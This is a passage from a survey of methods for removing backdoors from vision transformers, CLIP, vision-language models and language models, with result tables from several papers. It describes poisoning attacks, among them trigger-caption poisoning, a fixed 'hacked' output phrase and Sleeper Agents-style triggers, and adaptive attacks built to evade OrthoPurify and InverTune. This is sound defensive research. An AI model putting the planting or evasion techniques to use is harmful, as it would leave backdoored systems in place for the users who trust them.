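patches. ViT-B/16 uses 16-pixel patches, so a 224 by 224 image becomes 196 of them. The model turns each patch into a list of 768 numbers, called an embedding, and adds information about its position. The embeddings then pass through 12 blocks. Each block has an attention step, which moves information between patches, and a small network called an MLP, which processes each patch separately.

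In the attention step, the model computes a query q, a key k and a value v from each embedding. Patch i then receives

sum over j of a(i, j) v(j), with a(i, j) = softmax over j of [ q(i) · k(j) / √d ]

where d is the length of the queries and keys. The softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. A trigger in one corner can therefore influence every other patch in the first block, while a convolutional filter only combines nearby pixels.

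ViTs also replace batch normalisation with layer normalisation. Once training is over, batch normalisation rescales channel k with a fixed mean μ(k) and a fixed spread s(k). Layer normalisation instead computes both from the embedding z that it is rescaling:

batch: (z(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

layer: (z(k) − mean of z) / spread of z

Fine-tuning, FT-SAM, I-BAU and SAU need only weights and gradients, so in principle they run on a ViT unchanged. NAD needs maps of where a layer responds, which, despite the method's name, are different from the attention weights above. A defender can make similar maps for a ViT by arranging the patch embeddings in a 14 by 14 grid, but still has to choose which layers to use.

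Pruning methods need more adaptation. Fine-Pruning ranks the channels of the last convolutional layer and ANP usually works through batch normalisation, but a standard ViT has neither. CLP calculates each channel's sensitivity from fixed weights and the fixed scaling in batch normalisation. Layer normalisation scales each image differently, so the calculation no longer gives one number per channel. A defender could instead remove neurons in the MLPs, whole attention heads, or some of the 768 embedding dimensions, but it isn't obvious which of these would remove a backdoor while preserving performance on the ordinary task.

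Neural Cleanse can still search for a mask and a pattern on a ViT, because the model has gradients with respect to its input. But the search treats each pixel separately, while the model's first step combines all 256 pixels of a patch.

### Early defences that used the patches

The first defences designed for ViTs used these differences to examine or clean the input, leaving the backdoor in the model. *Defending Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformer via Patch Processing* (Doan, Lao and colleagues, 2022) compared two ViT designs with three convolutional networks. All the models were pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet-1K, and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, GTSRB or Tiny ImageNet. BadNets and WaNet had an ASR above 95% on the ViTs, so the ViT architecture alone did not protect against them.

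The researchers then either removed random patches from each image or shuffled its patches. Removing patches quickly disrupted BadNets on a ViT but hardly affected its clean accuracy on the two smaller tasks. Shuffling them sharply reduced clean accuracy under ReFool, an attack that blends a reflection into the whole picture, but the trigger mostly kept working. The defence repeats both operations and flags an image if removing patches changes the predicted class unusually often or if shuffling them changes it unusually rarely.

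On CIFAR-10, this method caught 90.08% of BadNets images on the ViT and wrongly flagged 0.52% of clean ones. On Tiny ImageNet, it caught 95.80% but wrongly flagged about 35% of clean images. Doan and colleagues describe false alarms on ViTs as below 3%, which doesn't hold for Tiny ImageNet, their largest dataset.

*Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers* (Subramanya, Saha and colleagues, 2022) tests a defence on ImageNet against a clean-label attack whose trigger patch is not visible in the training images. The defence finds the point that most influenced the prediction and covers it with a black square. On ViT-Base, it reduced the attack success rate from 61.4% to 16.4%, while clean accuracy fell from 79.04% to 76.94%. On ResNet50, the same approach raised the attack success rate from 34.8% to 37.2% and lowered accuracy by more than ten points.

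This contrast may partly come from the heat maps, which the researchers produced with one method for transformers and others for convolutional networks. The defence also assumes the defender roughly knows the trigger's size. Covering one square is unlikely to stop WaNet or LIRA, which change the whole image.

### Removing backdoors from vision transformers

There are still few tests of purification on ViTs. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) states that defences that work well on convolutional models do significantly worse on ViTs, citing BackdoorBench and its CIFAR-100 leaderboard. This general summary of the benchmark's results doesn't distinguish methods that fail on ViTs from methods that only need a different layer to prune.

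Raj, Roy and colleagues examine one method, Neural Cleanse, more closely in *We must protect the Transformers*. They planted fixed-trigger backdoors in two convolutional networks, two pure transformers (ViT and DeiT) and two designs that combine attention with convolution (ConViT and Compact Transformer). Neural Cleanse normally flags a model when the smallest mask scores above 2. The last two columns of the table show percentage accuracy on GTSRB after repair with the reconstructed trigger and the real one, respectively.

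| Model | Score, CIFAR-10 | Score, GTSRB | Repair with reconstructed trigger | Repair with real trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 3.09 | 2.18 | 94.6 | 94.0 |
| ViT | 1.71 | Wrong class | 87.1 | 96.0 |
| DeiT | 1.31 | Wrong class | 85.3 | 94.0 |
| ConViT | 2.21 | 2.21 | 91.3 | 97.2 |
| Compact Transformer | 2.75 | 2.45 | 74.0 | 95.0 |

Neural Cleanse missed the backdoor in both pure transformers on CIFAR-10 and picked the wrong class on GTSRB. The ViT result was close, with relevant mask sizes of 0.81 and 0.819. Neural Cleanse identified the target class in both mixed designs, but the repair of the Compact Transformer was the worst of all. Finding the right class is therefore not enough if the reconstructed trigger is poor. All the transformers did well when repaired with the real trigger, so the difficulty was in finding the trigger, not in retraining. Raj and colleagues suggest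 searching over patches instead of pixels.

Fine-Pruning and Neural Cleanse both fail against at least one attack built for ViTs. *DF-LoGiT* (2026) describes a backdoor whose trigger has three parts, and tests a version of Fine-Pruning that removes MLP neurons from all 12 blocks. After pruning and fine-tuning, the ASR still averaged 92.51% with two parts of the trigger present and was 100% with all three. Neural Cleanse found neither the target class nor a working trigger, even when the researchers limited its mask to 2% of the image. Like Grond on convolutional networks, an attack designed for ViTs shows what a capable attacker can achieve, but it is weaker evidence of how the same defences would do against BadNets on a ViT.

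In a more ordinary test, Dunnett and colleagues adapted their pruning method, which learns a mask and its inverse, to remove embedding dimensions from ViT-B/16. The models were trained on GTSRB with 10% poisoning, and the defender had 2, 10 or 100 clean images per class. The table shows the median ASR (%) after pruning.

| Attack | 2 images per class | 10 images per class | 100 images per class |
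|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 2.2 | 6.9 | 4.9 |
| BPP (fewer colours) | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Input-Aware | 67.4 | 73.4 | 67.3 |

The method lowered clean accuracy by at most about 4%. It removed BadNets and BPP with as few as 86 images in total, but using 4,300 images did not improve its performance against Input-Aware. On small convolutional networks, by contrast, Input-Aware was usually easy to remove. In their tests on convolutional networks, Dunnett and colleagues single out Blended and ISSBA, not Input-Aware, as difficult for this method.

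A possible explanation is that a ViT compares distant patches easily, so it might use the same dimensions for the ordinary task and for checking whether an Input-Aware pattern matches its image. Embedding dimensions might also be the wrong part to prune for this attack. The researchers call the test preliminary and suggest pruning the parts of the network that compute queries, keys and values instead. One pruning method tested on one dataset is not enough to show that input-dependent triggers are generally harder to remove from ViTs.

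Methods that retrain the weights may transfer more easily. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* tested BI-BAU on ViT-B/32, which uses 32-pixel patches. The model was initialised from CLIP's image encoder and fully fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 with 10% poisoning. The targeted version of BI-BAU left an average residual attack success rate, which the paper calls Q-ASR, of 5.08% and lowered clean accuracy by 5.70 points. The untargeted version left 10.27% and lowered accuracy by 8.06 points. In the CIFAR-10 results described earlier, the targeted version lowered accuracy by between 3.6 and 6.2 points, so the drop on this ViT is not unusual.

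A low ASR for the original trigger may be even less reassuring on a ViT than on a convolutional network. Deng and Zhou (2024) found in *One Pixel is All I Need* that ViTs respond more strongly to patterns that only resemble the trigger. When a ViT was trained with a white square in one patch as the trigger, a square at the same position within other patches also activated the backdoor, and often a black square did too. They link this to the first layer, which processes every patch with the same weights. Tests of purification on ViTs should therefore include moved and recoloured triggers. None of the purification results above shows how the repaired ViTs respond to them.

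### More classes, attention or more parameters?

Moving from a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 to a ViT on ImageNet-1K changes the dataset, the architecture and the number of parameters all at once. Some of the evidence lets us partly separate their effects.

Abad and colleagues found that NAD and I-BAU collapse on ImageNet-1K with all four networks, including the relatively small ResNet-18, so the collapse does not require a transformer or a very large model. The cause must lie in the dataset, or in settings that do not suit it. ImageNet-1K has more classes and larger images than CIFAR-100, and the experiment didn't vary these separately. More classes increase the work for Neural Cleanse, which needs a thousand searches instead of ten. Larger images can also change the effect of a setting. If a defence limits the Euclidean length of a perturbation to the same value for 32-pixel and 224-pixel images,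 the typical change per pixel must be seven times smaller in the larger image, which has 49 times as many pixels.

Architecture also seems to matter when the dataset stays the same. On CIFAR-100, many defences did worst on ViT-B/16. Trap and Replace, for example, reduced the ASR to about 7% on DenseNet-121 but only to about 51% on the ViT. On MNIST, many defences preserved the accuracy of the convolutional networks but lowered the ViT's. The Neural Cleanse results also suggest that architecture matters. However, Dunnett and colleagues found that the ASR after some pruning methods also varied greatly among convolutional networks (VGG, ResNet, EfficientNet and MobileNet).

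Pretraining complicates these comparisons. Large ViTs are usually pretrained on a big dataset before being fine-tuned on a small one, because they overfit if trained from scratch. The ViT in the CIFAR-100 comparison was probably pretrained, since it reached 91% clean accuracy, compared with 72% to 79% for the convolutional networks. If a defence works poorly on that ViT, the cause might be the pretrained features rather than attention. The patch-processing study avoids much of this problem because its convolutional networks had the same kind of pretraining, and missing patches still affected the ViTs differently. But that study is about detection, and no purification test here gives both architectures the same pretraining.

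These experiments provide the least evidence about the effect of parameter count. ViT-B/16 has about 86 million parameters, while the standard ImageNet version of VGG-19 has about 144 million, so a difference between them can't be explained simply by the ViT being larger. To measure the effect of size, researchers would need to change only the number of parameters and keep the dataset, pretraining and architecture the same, which none of these experiments did.

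## Do they carry over to models that combine images and text?

The older methods carry over only partly. On CLIP, which matches images with captions, fine-tuning on clean data removes some backdoors but barely affects others. On models that answer questions about images, pruning and fine-tuning may work on one task and fail on another. Newer methods designed for models that combine images and text often bring the ASR below 1%, although most of those figures come from the methods' own designers. Input-dependent triggers do not seem to be the main difficulty here either, since WaNet is among the easier backdoors to remove from CLIP.

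### What a target class becomes in CLIP

CLIP consists of two networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, its embedding, and the text encoder does the same for a caption. The similarity s(i, j) between picture i and caption j is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. OpenAI trained the original CLIP on about 400 million pictures with captions, without class labels. For a batch of N pairs, training minimises

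L = −(1/2N) × sum over i of [ log( exp(s(i, i)/τ) / sum over j of exp(s(i, j)/τ) ) + log( exp(s(i, i)/τ) / sum over j of exp(s(j, i)/τ) ) ]

The first term rewards the model for picking out a picture's own caption from all the captions in the batch, and the second for picking out a caption's own picture. The temperature τ sets how much small differences in similarity matter. To use CLIP as a classifier, users write a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a banana", and the model chooses the caption closest to the picture. They can change the classes without retraining the model.

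To plant a backdoor, an attacker adds the trigger to some pictures and replaces their captions with captions about the target. Contrastive training then pulls the embeddings of triggered pictures towards those captions. *Neural Antidote* (Kong, Fang and colleagues, 2025) poisoned 1,500 of 500,000 training pairs this way, with "banana" as the target. In its plot of the embeddings, triggered pictures were close enough to the target to be labelled "banana", but noticeably apart from real pictures of bananas. *InverTune* (Sun, Li and colleagues) also found that triggered pictures formed their own cluster.

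The attacker's target is a region of the embedding space, described by a caption, instead of one class from a fixed list. This is a problem for Neural Cleanse, which searches for a trigger for each class in turn. An attacker can choose any phrase or sentence as the target, so Neural Cleanse has no complete list to go through.

### Fine-tuning on clean captions

CleanCLIP, the usual baseline, fine-tunes both encoders on clean pairs with a second loss added to the contrastive one:

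L(CleanCLIP) = L + λ × L(altered copies)

The second loss trains the model to match each picture with a distorted copy of itself, and each caption with a reworded copy. Because this trains the encoders separately, it should weaken the link between the trigger in the picture and the target in the caption.

Kong and colleagues tested CleanCLIP, ordinary contrastive fine-tuning and their own method, Class-wise Backdoor Prompt Tuning (CBPT), on a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder. The table gives the ASR on ImageNet-1K, in per cent.

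| Attack | No defence | Fine-tuning | CleanCLIP | CBPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 96.51 | 43.52 | 19.40 | 0.08 |
| Blended | 97.61 | 19.72 | 8.11 | 0.32 |
| WaNet | 86.00 | 48.50 | 26.47 | 0.35 |
| ISSBA | 41.66 | 1.72 | 0.65 | 0.17 |
| TrojVQA | 97.86 | 83.08 | 45.78 | 0.27 |
| BadCLIP | 98.81 | 95.68 | 94.44 | 0.54 |

The last two attacks were designed for models that handle both images and text. TrojVQA puts one trigger in the picture and another in the text, and the backdoor activates only when both are present. BadCLIP optimises a patch so that triggered pictures resemble the target in the embedding space, and is also designed to keep the poisoned weights close to the originals. The CleanCLIP defence hardly affected BadCLIP.

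However, the 94.44% figure is near the top of the published range. Sun and colleagues measured an ASR of 75.17% for BadCLIP after CleanCLIP on the same type of network. In *Perturb and Recover*, Singh, Croce and Hein got 40.1% after adjusting the learning rate and batch size, and 89.6% with the BadCLIP paper's settings. Clean accuracy was almost the same in both cases (53.8% and 54.0%), so the lower ASR did not come from damaging the model more.

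Singh and colleagues also found that CleanCLIP's second loss may contribute little to the removal. They tested it on a BadNets patch made of coloured stripes, and raising λ as high as 1,000 hurt clean accuracy without lowering the ASR much. Raising the learning rate from 0.00001 to 0.00003 cut the ASR from 89.1% to 16.8%, though clean accuracy fell from 55.5% to 49.8%. They conclude that CleanCLIP removes this backdoor only when it moves the weights far from where the attacker left them. Fine-tuning seems to remove backdoors from small classifiers in much the same way.

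The second loss does help if the distortions resemble the trigger. Researchers had mostly tested CleanCLIP on triggers made of random noise, which is similar to some of its distortions. Singh and colleagues replaced the noise with stripes, faint triangles or the word "Watermarked", and CleanCLIP did much worse. When they added stripes to its distortions, the ASR of a striped overlay fell from 61.8% to 0.1%, but that of the watermark fell only from 42.4% to 34.6%. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't choose the right distortions in advance, so a static trigger can evade CleanCLIP if it doesn't resemble the distortions used.

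### Pushing the model away from its poisoned state

Perturb and Recover (PAR) uses the distance from the poisoned model directly. For each clean picture x, it compares the current embedding φ(x) with the embedding φ₀(x) from a frozen copy of the poisoned model:

S = average of ‖φ(x) − φ₀(x)‖² = 2 − 2 × average cosine similarity

PAR does the same for captions. It then minimises the contrastive loss minus half the sum of the two distances, so training pushes the encoders away from the poisoned model while keeping images matched to their captions. Once either distance passes a threshold, usually 2.15, PAR drops that distance from the loss. At 2.15, the average cosine between the new and old embeddings is about −0.08, so they are roughly at right angles.

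Moving the embeddings far from their old positions can't by itself guarantee that the backdoor is removed. The contrastive loss depends only on the angles between picture and caption embeddings. If fine-tuning rotated every embedding in the same way, all of them would be far from their old positions, but each triggered picture would still be just as close to the target caption. PAR therefore has to be judged by its results. The table shows the ASR on ImageNet-1K for CLIP with ResNet-50, in per cent.

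| Trigger | No defence | CleanCLIP, retuned | PAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, noise patch | 99.2 | 14.5 | 6.3 |
| BadNets, striped patch | 99.8 | 62.3 | 42.4 |
| Blended, noise | 99.4 | 19.5 | 0.0 |
| Blended, stripes | 95.6 | 61.8 | 0.1 |
| Blended, triangles | 85.7 | 48.7 | 10.3 |
| Blended, "Watermarked" | 95.6 | 42.4 | 18.1 |
| WaNet | 99.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| BadCLIP | 98.8 | 40.1 | 30.4 |

PAR does at least as well as CleanCLIP on every trigger, with similar clean accuracy, but it doesn't reliably remove the striped patch or BadCLIP. Both methods remove WaNet completely on this task, but when Singh and colleagues tested how the same WaNet models matched captions to pictures, the target was still among the top five captions for 5.1% of triggered pictures after CleanCLIP and 2.3% after PAR.

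PAR needs no information about the trigger, but it uses 250,000 clean pairs, which is only 1/1,600 of CLIP's training data but still a lot to collect and check by hand. Synthetic pairs can replace them, with some loss of clean accuracy. On a CLIP model with a ViT-B/32 encoder and a striped patch as the trigger, PAR with 250,000 real pairs left an ASR of 50.1% and a clean accuracy of 54.4%. With the same number of synthetic pairs, ASR was 15.9% and clean accuracy was 50.0%. With 500,000 synthetic pairs, they were 3.7% and 48.0%. As with small classifiers, unfamiliar data removed more of the backdoor but also reduced accuracy more.

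PAR also reduces accuracy when there is no backdoor to remove. It lowered the ImageNet accuracy of a clean ResNet-50 model from 59.6% to 54.3%, which is a large loss if the defence is used only as a precaution.

### Changing the captions instead of the encoders

CBPT leaves both encoders as they are and changes the captions that stand for the classes. In place of "a photo of a", each class gets four learned vectors next to its name. These vectors don't have to correspond to real words. The method alternates between two steps:

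1. For each clean picture, take the wrong class that the model finds most similar as a guess at the target. Then search for a small perturbation that moves the picture's embedding away from its original position and towards a real picture of that class.
2. Adjust the learned vectors so that the model classifies both the clean and the perturbed picture correctly, and gives the perturbed picture a low score for the guessed class.

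The perturbations stand in for the trigger. Since triggered pictures lie apart from real pictures of the target, the new captions can in principle exclude them without excluding the real ones. The results depend on which real picture guides the search. Against BadCLIP, the attack success rate was 24.71% when Kong and colleagues guided the search with the real picture closest to the perturbed one, 7.61% with a random picture and 0.54% with the farthest.

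Average clean accuracy over seven attacks was 58.87% before CBPT was applied and 58.86% afterwards. CBPT used 16 labelled images per class, or 16,000 in total, but the paper reports that it was also effective against BadCLIP with only one per class.

These are the best results so far for a CLIP classifier, but they apply only when the list of classes is known. The image encoder still moves triggered pictures to the same place. Anyone who searches a photo collection with ordinary captions, or builds the encoder into another model, is not using the new captions and so is unprotected. CBPT repairs the last step of the decision but does not purify the model in the sense used for image classifiers.

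### Finding the target first

InverTune does change the encoders, and tries to find the target before it starts. It begins with one perturbation that makes the model misclassify as many pictures as possible, whatever the wrong answer. In a clean model the wrong answers should be spread over many classes. In a backdoored one they tend to go to the target, because the backdoor has made that region unusually easy to reach. InverTune therefore picks the label

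t = the y that maximises [ share of perturbed pictures labelled y − share of clean pictures labelled y ]

In a test with "mushroom" as the target, that label's share rose by 97.23 points. The next largest rise was 2.13 points, for "agaric", a kind of mushroom.

Once it has a target, InverTune searches for a trigger made up of a mask and a pattern, as Neural Cleanse does. The trigger should move pictures towards the target caption while changing their appearance and embeddings as little as possible. InverTune then finds the layers and neurons that respond most to this trigger and fine-tunes only those, so that they respond the same way whether or not the trigger is present. Another loss term keeps the similarity between clean pictures and their captions close to its original value.

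On ResNet-50, InverTune lowered BadCLIP's ASR from 98.36% to 0.49% and WaNet's from 96.18% to 0.09%, with clean accuracy of about 55%. No fixed pattern can reproduce WaNet's warp, but the pattern InverTune reconstructed still sent 90.81% of pictures to the target. Unlike Neural Cleanse, InverTune already has a target, so it only needs a pattern that activates much the same neurons as the warp. The repair worked less well when Sun and colleagues skipped the reconstruction and fine-tuned on the first perturbation instead, leaving an ASR of 25.74% for WaNet and 54.33% for BadCLIP.

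The method's weak point is that it guesses the target from the thousand ImageNet labels. When Sun and colleagues deliberately gave it wrong labels, the ASR was still only 0.97% with "agaric", but 49.38% with the third-ranked label, "maillot", and 78.88% with "bee", chosen at random. They argue that ImageNet's labels are varied enough for one of them to be close to almost any target. That may be true of objects, but it is less obvious for a target such as a political slogan or a whole sentence.

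They also tested two attackers who knew the method and trained triggers to be hard to reconstruct. One attacker reduced the reconstructed trigger's success rate to 63.51%, but the final repair still brought the attack success rate down to 0.01%.

| Method | Clean data in the main tests | What it has to find | What it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CleanCLIP | 250,000 pairs in Singh and colleagues' tests | Nothing, but its distortions need to resemble the trigger | Both encoders |
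| PAR | 250,000 real or synthetic pairs | Nothing | Both encoders |
| CBPT | 16 labelled images per class | A perturbation for each image, from a known list of classes | The captions for the classes |
| InverTune | 50,000 images, and a batch of 64 for the final repair | The target label, then one mask and pattern | Selected neurons |

These methods are hard to rank across papers. For BadCLIP on ViT-B/32, Singh and colleagues, who designed PAR, report an attack success rate (ASR) of 18.2% after applying it, while Sun and colleagues report 76.37%. The two groups trained their backdoored models differently. Bias against a competing method doesn't obviously explain the gap, because on ResNet-50 Sun and colleagues report a lower ASR after PAR (17.78%) than Singh and colleagues do (30.4%).

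### Old methods on a model that answers in text

LLaVA-1.5-7B passes an image through CLIP's image encoder, then through a small network called the adapter, which converts the encoder's output into a form that the language model can read alongside a question. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, the paper that introduced OrthoPurify, mainly considers an attacker who fine-tunes only the adapter. The encoder and the language model are public, so a user could detect changes to them by comparing their weights with the published ones.

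The attacker fine-tunes the model on 3,000 examples, normally with 10% of them poisoned, until it answers any image containing a trigger with "you have been hacked lol". An attack counts as successful if the answer contains that phrase.

The researchers modified four standard defences to work on the adapter, which makes this one of the more direct tests of whether they transfer. Clean fine-tuning and Fine-Pruning used 1,000 clean examples and ANP used 500, while CLP needs none. Each table cell gives the ASR in per cent, followed by the score on clean pictures. The caption score, CIDEr, measures how closely the wording matches captions written by people, and can exceed 100. The score for questions is a percentage.

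| Defence | BadNets, captions | BadNets, questions | WaNet, captions | WaNet, questions | ISSBA, captions | ISSBA, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.41 / 121.48 | 92.29 / 76.92 | 98.63 / 121.48 | 95.70 / 76.14 | 98.44 / 126.74 | 99.22 / 66.41 |
| Clean fine-tuning | 98.44 / 134.64 | 99.22 / 67.06 | 96.29 / 129.83 | 87.50 / 69.14 | 83.59 / 135.85 | 94.34 / 64.52 |
| Fine-Pruning | 0.59 / 129.09 | 4.49 / 65.36 | 52.34 / 126.89 | 21.68 / 67.58 | 16.99 / 129.75 | 89.45 / 63.61 |
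| ANP | 74.20 / 123.82 | 83.01 / 62.96 | 81.60 / 124.54 | 4.10 / 36.46 | 8.80 / 125.77 | 0.20 / 17.97 |
| CLP | 59.77 / 115.82 | 4.10 / 71.16 | 26.17 / 120.42 | 19.34 / 71.48 | 2.93 / 116.11 | 92.19 / 60.55 |
| OrthoPurify | 0 / 125.85 | 0 / 77.47 | 0 / 126.20 | 0 / 79.69 | 0 / 125.12 | 0 / 66.80 |

Fine-tuning usually removes BadNets and WaNet from a small classifier but has almost no effect on them in models that combine images and text. The pruning methods work inconsistently. Fine-Pruning and CLP both remove most of the ISSBA backdoor when the model writes captions, but almost none of it when the model answers questions. ANP removes ISSBA from the question-answering model but also destroys most of the model's ability to answer. Blended is again harder to remove than the input-dependent triggers, with an ASR of at least 51% after each of the four older methods on both tasks.

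The results differ on Qwen3-VL-8B, whose adapter feeds into several layers of the language model. Fine-tuning cut WaNet's ASR on captioning from 99.80% to 4.88% without lowering the captioning score. On question answering, it cut the ASR to zero, but the score fell from 84.86 to 36.65. Fine-Pruning, which had worked on BadNets in LLaVA, left the ASR at 94% or more.

The older methods might still work on such models despite these failures, because each ran with largely fixed settings, some of which may have been unsuitable. On Qwen3-VL captions, ASR was exactly the same with ANP as with no defence for all six attacks, so ANP may never have pruned the neurons responsible for the backdoor.

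### Removing directions from the weight update

OrthoPurify starts from an advantage that most defenders of small classifiers don't have, which is a public copy of the weights from before the attack. It treats each weight matrix in the adapter separately:

1. Subtract the pretrained weights from the suspicious ones. The difference, ΔW, is everything that fine-tuning changed, including both the ordinary task and any backdoor.
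2. Break ΔW down by singular value decomposition, ΔW = UΣVᵀ. Each column of V is a direction in the layer's input, and the matching number in Σ says how strongly the update responds to it. Keep the ten strongest directions.
3. Make a clean reference by fine-tuning the pretrained adapter for eight steps on 64 clean examples. Find the ten strongest directions of that update in the same way.
4. Compare the two sets using principal angles. The first angle is the smallest between any direction in one set's span and any in the other's. The next is the smallest among the directions at right angles to the first pair, and so on.
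5. Treat a direction of the suspicious update as "hijacked" if its angle is above 50 degrees.
6. Collect these directions in a matrix D and remove them from the update:

W(purified) = W(suspicious) − ΔW D Dᵀ

As an invented example, suppose the suspicious update uses directions a and b, the clean one uses a and c, and all three are at right angles to each other. The principal angles are 0 and 90 degrees, so OrthoPurify keeps a and removes b. For an input along b, the formula gives W(suspicious)b − ΔWb, which equals the pretrained weights applied to b. The purified layer therefore responds to b as it did before the attacker changed it, and still responds to a as it did after fine-tuning.

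A reference this rough is enough because it only has to identify the right directions. After two steps, the hijacked directions it identified had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with those from a fully trained clean model. For each of the six attacks on LLaVA, most of the five strongest directions had angles below 30 degrees and one had an angle above 70, so 50 degrees falls in a natural gap.

The whole procedure took 46 seconds on one graphics card, compared with more than two and a half hours on two cards for ANP. It reduced the ASR to zero in all 24 combinations of attack, model and task in the main tests, but sometimes lowered the clean score. For VLOOD, another attack designed for these models, LLaVA's question-answering score fell from 70.18 to 61.39.

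### What the hijacked directions do

The researchers tested whether removing other directions would work as well. Against BadNets, OrthoPurify removed three directions. Removing three chosen at random from the ten strongest instead left an average ASR of 70.7%, and removing the three closest to the clean reference left 83.79%. For WaNet and ISSBA, however, removing the closest directions also reduced the ASR to zero and lowered the caption score. Keeping only the hijacked directions and dropping the rest of the update did not preserve a strong backdoor. The backdoor therefore depends on the hijacked directions and also on some that serve the ordinary task.

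This makes it harder to interpret another of the paper's measurements. The researchers calculated how much of the update's energy (the sum of its squared values) along the hijacked directions remained after each defence. The four older methods each left at least 93%, and OrthoPurify left at most 17%. Yet the ASR on BadNets captions was 0.59% after Fine-Pruning, so a model can keep nearly all of that energy while almost never responding to the trigger.

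The backdoor may be dormant in such a model. That would fit the paper's retraining test, in which the backdoor returned faster after Fine-Pruning or CLP than after OrthoPurify. After either of the older methods, 50 poisoned examples were enough to restore a high ASR. The test has no curve for an adapter that never had a backdoor, so it doesn't show how close OrthoPurify comes to removing the backdoor completely.

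OrthoPurify can repair a model that has a backdoor, but it can't detect whether a model has one, because a large angle doesn't prove that a backdoor is present. It also found directions to remove in all four clean models it was tested on, including the LLaVA model whose score on questions fell by four points.

### How far the result extends

OrthoPurify also worked when the attacker fine-tuned all 7.06 billion parameters of LLaVA rather than just an adapter, reducing BadNets' attack success rate from 100% to zero without lowering the caption score. On a CLIP model with a ViT-L/14 encoder, it reduced BadNets' success rate on ImageNet-1K from 95.29% to zero, while clean accuracy rose from 70.70% to 70.90%. This is much better than the collapse of NAD and I-BAU would suggest for a large dataset, but it covers only one static trigger.

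All of these tests assume that the attack happened after the public weights were released. If the public weights already contained the backdoor, it would not appear in ΔW, so projecting part of the update away would leave it in place. The methods for CLIP don't need an earlier copy of the model, so they could at least be tried on a backdoor from pretraining.

The clean examples can come from a different source, although the caption score may fall. With photographs from Flickr instead of the original COCO dataset, the attack success rate of BadNets was still zero, but the caption score fell from 121.48 to 111.80.

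Counting how often the output contains one fixed phrase has the same weakness here as in a language model, because a purified model could give damaged answers to triggered pictures without repeating the phrase. The paper shows a few normal captions for triggered pictures, but it scores caption quality only on clean pictures.

The input-dependent attacks tested are also fairly mild. The WaNet models were trained without the noise mode that forces a classifier to recognise one exact warp. The main tests of CBPT, PAR, InverTune and OrthoPurify all omit Input-Aware, which resisted pruning on a vision transformer.

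### An attacker who hides the angle

An attacker who knows OrthoPurify can try to keep the backdoor inside the directions that clean fine-tuning uses. The paper tests this by adding a penalty to the attacker's training loss:

λ × ‖ΔW (I − VVᵀ)‖²

Here V contains the directions of the clean reference, so the penalty grows with the part of the update that lies outside them. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR), in per cent, of a BadNets attack on LLaVA captions.

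| λ | No defence | 50° threshold | 30° threshold | 20° threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.1 | 97.7 | 95.3 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| 0.25 | 99.2 | 95.3 | 25.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.27 | 93.8 | 91.4 | 10.9 | 0.0 |
| 0.28 | 5.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Even a weak penalty defeats the default threshold almost completely, so the defender in this test had to lower it. The paper suggests choosing the lowest threshold that preserves the score on clean data, which would not require knowing about the attack. This seems reasonable, since purifying the ordinary BadNets model at 20 degrees lowered its caption score only from 112.7 to 112.2. But the main results use 50 degrees, and the 20-degree setting has been tested against this attacker with only one trigger, one model and one task.

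A second attacker tried to move the backdoor out of the ten strongest directions by penalising large singular values. This worked less well, and the attack success rate was at most 7.6% after OrthoPurify.

### Filtering each query

PurMM and CleanSight intervene while the model is answering, using signs of abnormal attention to the image, and leave the backdoor in the weights. They therefore need access to the model's internals, but not a clean copy of the model from before the attack.

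In the OrthoPurify paper's comparison on LLaVA captions, PurMM and CleanSight both reduced the attack success rate (ASR) of BadNets to zero. They did less well against TrojVLM, which inserts the attacker's phrase at a random point in an otherwise normal caption. PurMM left an ASR of 50.0% and CleanSight 11.7%, while OrthoPurify reduced it to zero. The paper suggests that inserting a phrase disturbs the model's attention less than replacing the whole answer does.

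Filtering also slows down every answer. The average time per query rose from 1.47 seconds to 4.69 seconds with PurMM and 2.20 seconds with CleanSight. OrthoPurify repairs the model once, which takes about 50 seconds, so it takes less total time than PurMM after roughly 16 queries and less than CleanSight after roughly 68.

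## Do they carry over to language models?

Fine-tuning and pruning, the simplest repairs for image classifiers, often leave a language model's backdoor in place. Trigger inversion is also harder, because text can't change by tiny amounts as pixels can, and a language model has no short list of possible outputs to check. Some newer methods bring the attack success rate close to zero, but most of them work only if the defender knows the trigger, or at least what the attacker wants the model to do. Input-dependent triggers again don't explain most of the failures, although few tests include them.

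### What changes when the input is text

Given a prompt x, a language model with weights θ assigns a probability p(y | x, θ) to each possible response y. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, describe the goal of removal as finding new weights θ′ such that

p(y | T(x), θ′) ≈ p(y | x, θ)

p(y | x, θ′) ≈ p(y | x, θ)

The repaired model should answer a triggered prompt the way the backdoored model answered the same prompt without the trigger, and its answers to all other prompts should stay the same. This standard is stricter than a low attack success rate.

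Image methods such as Neural Cleanse and I-BAU use gradients to change pixels a little at a time. Text can't be changed this way because tokens are discrete. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, trying every three-token trigger would mean testing 10¹⁵ of them. A defender can instead adjust the tokens' embeddings, but the result may not match any real text.

The attacker's target is also open-ended, as in CLIP, so a defender can't list every possible behaviour in advance. The attacks described below make a language model insult the user, refuse a harmless request, answer a harmful one, put a secret key into a program, switch to French or transfer money.

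Most tests use fixed strings as triggers, such as the made-up word "BadMagic" at a random position, or the prefix "Current year: 2024" from the *Sleeper Agents* experiments. These are static triggers, much like a patch on an image. A style trigger rewrites the whole prompt, for example in the style of Shakespeare, while a syntax trigger rewrites it into a particular sentence structure. Both are input-dependent, because the resulting words differ from prompt to prompt.

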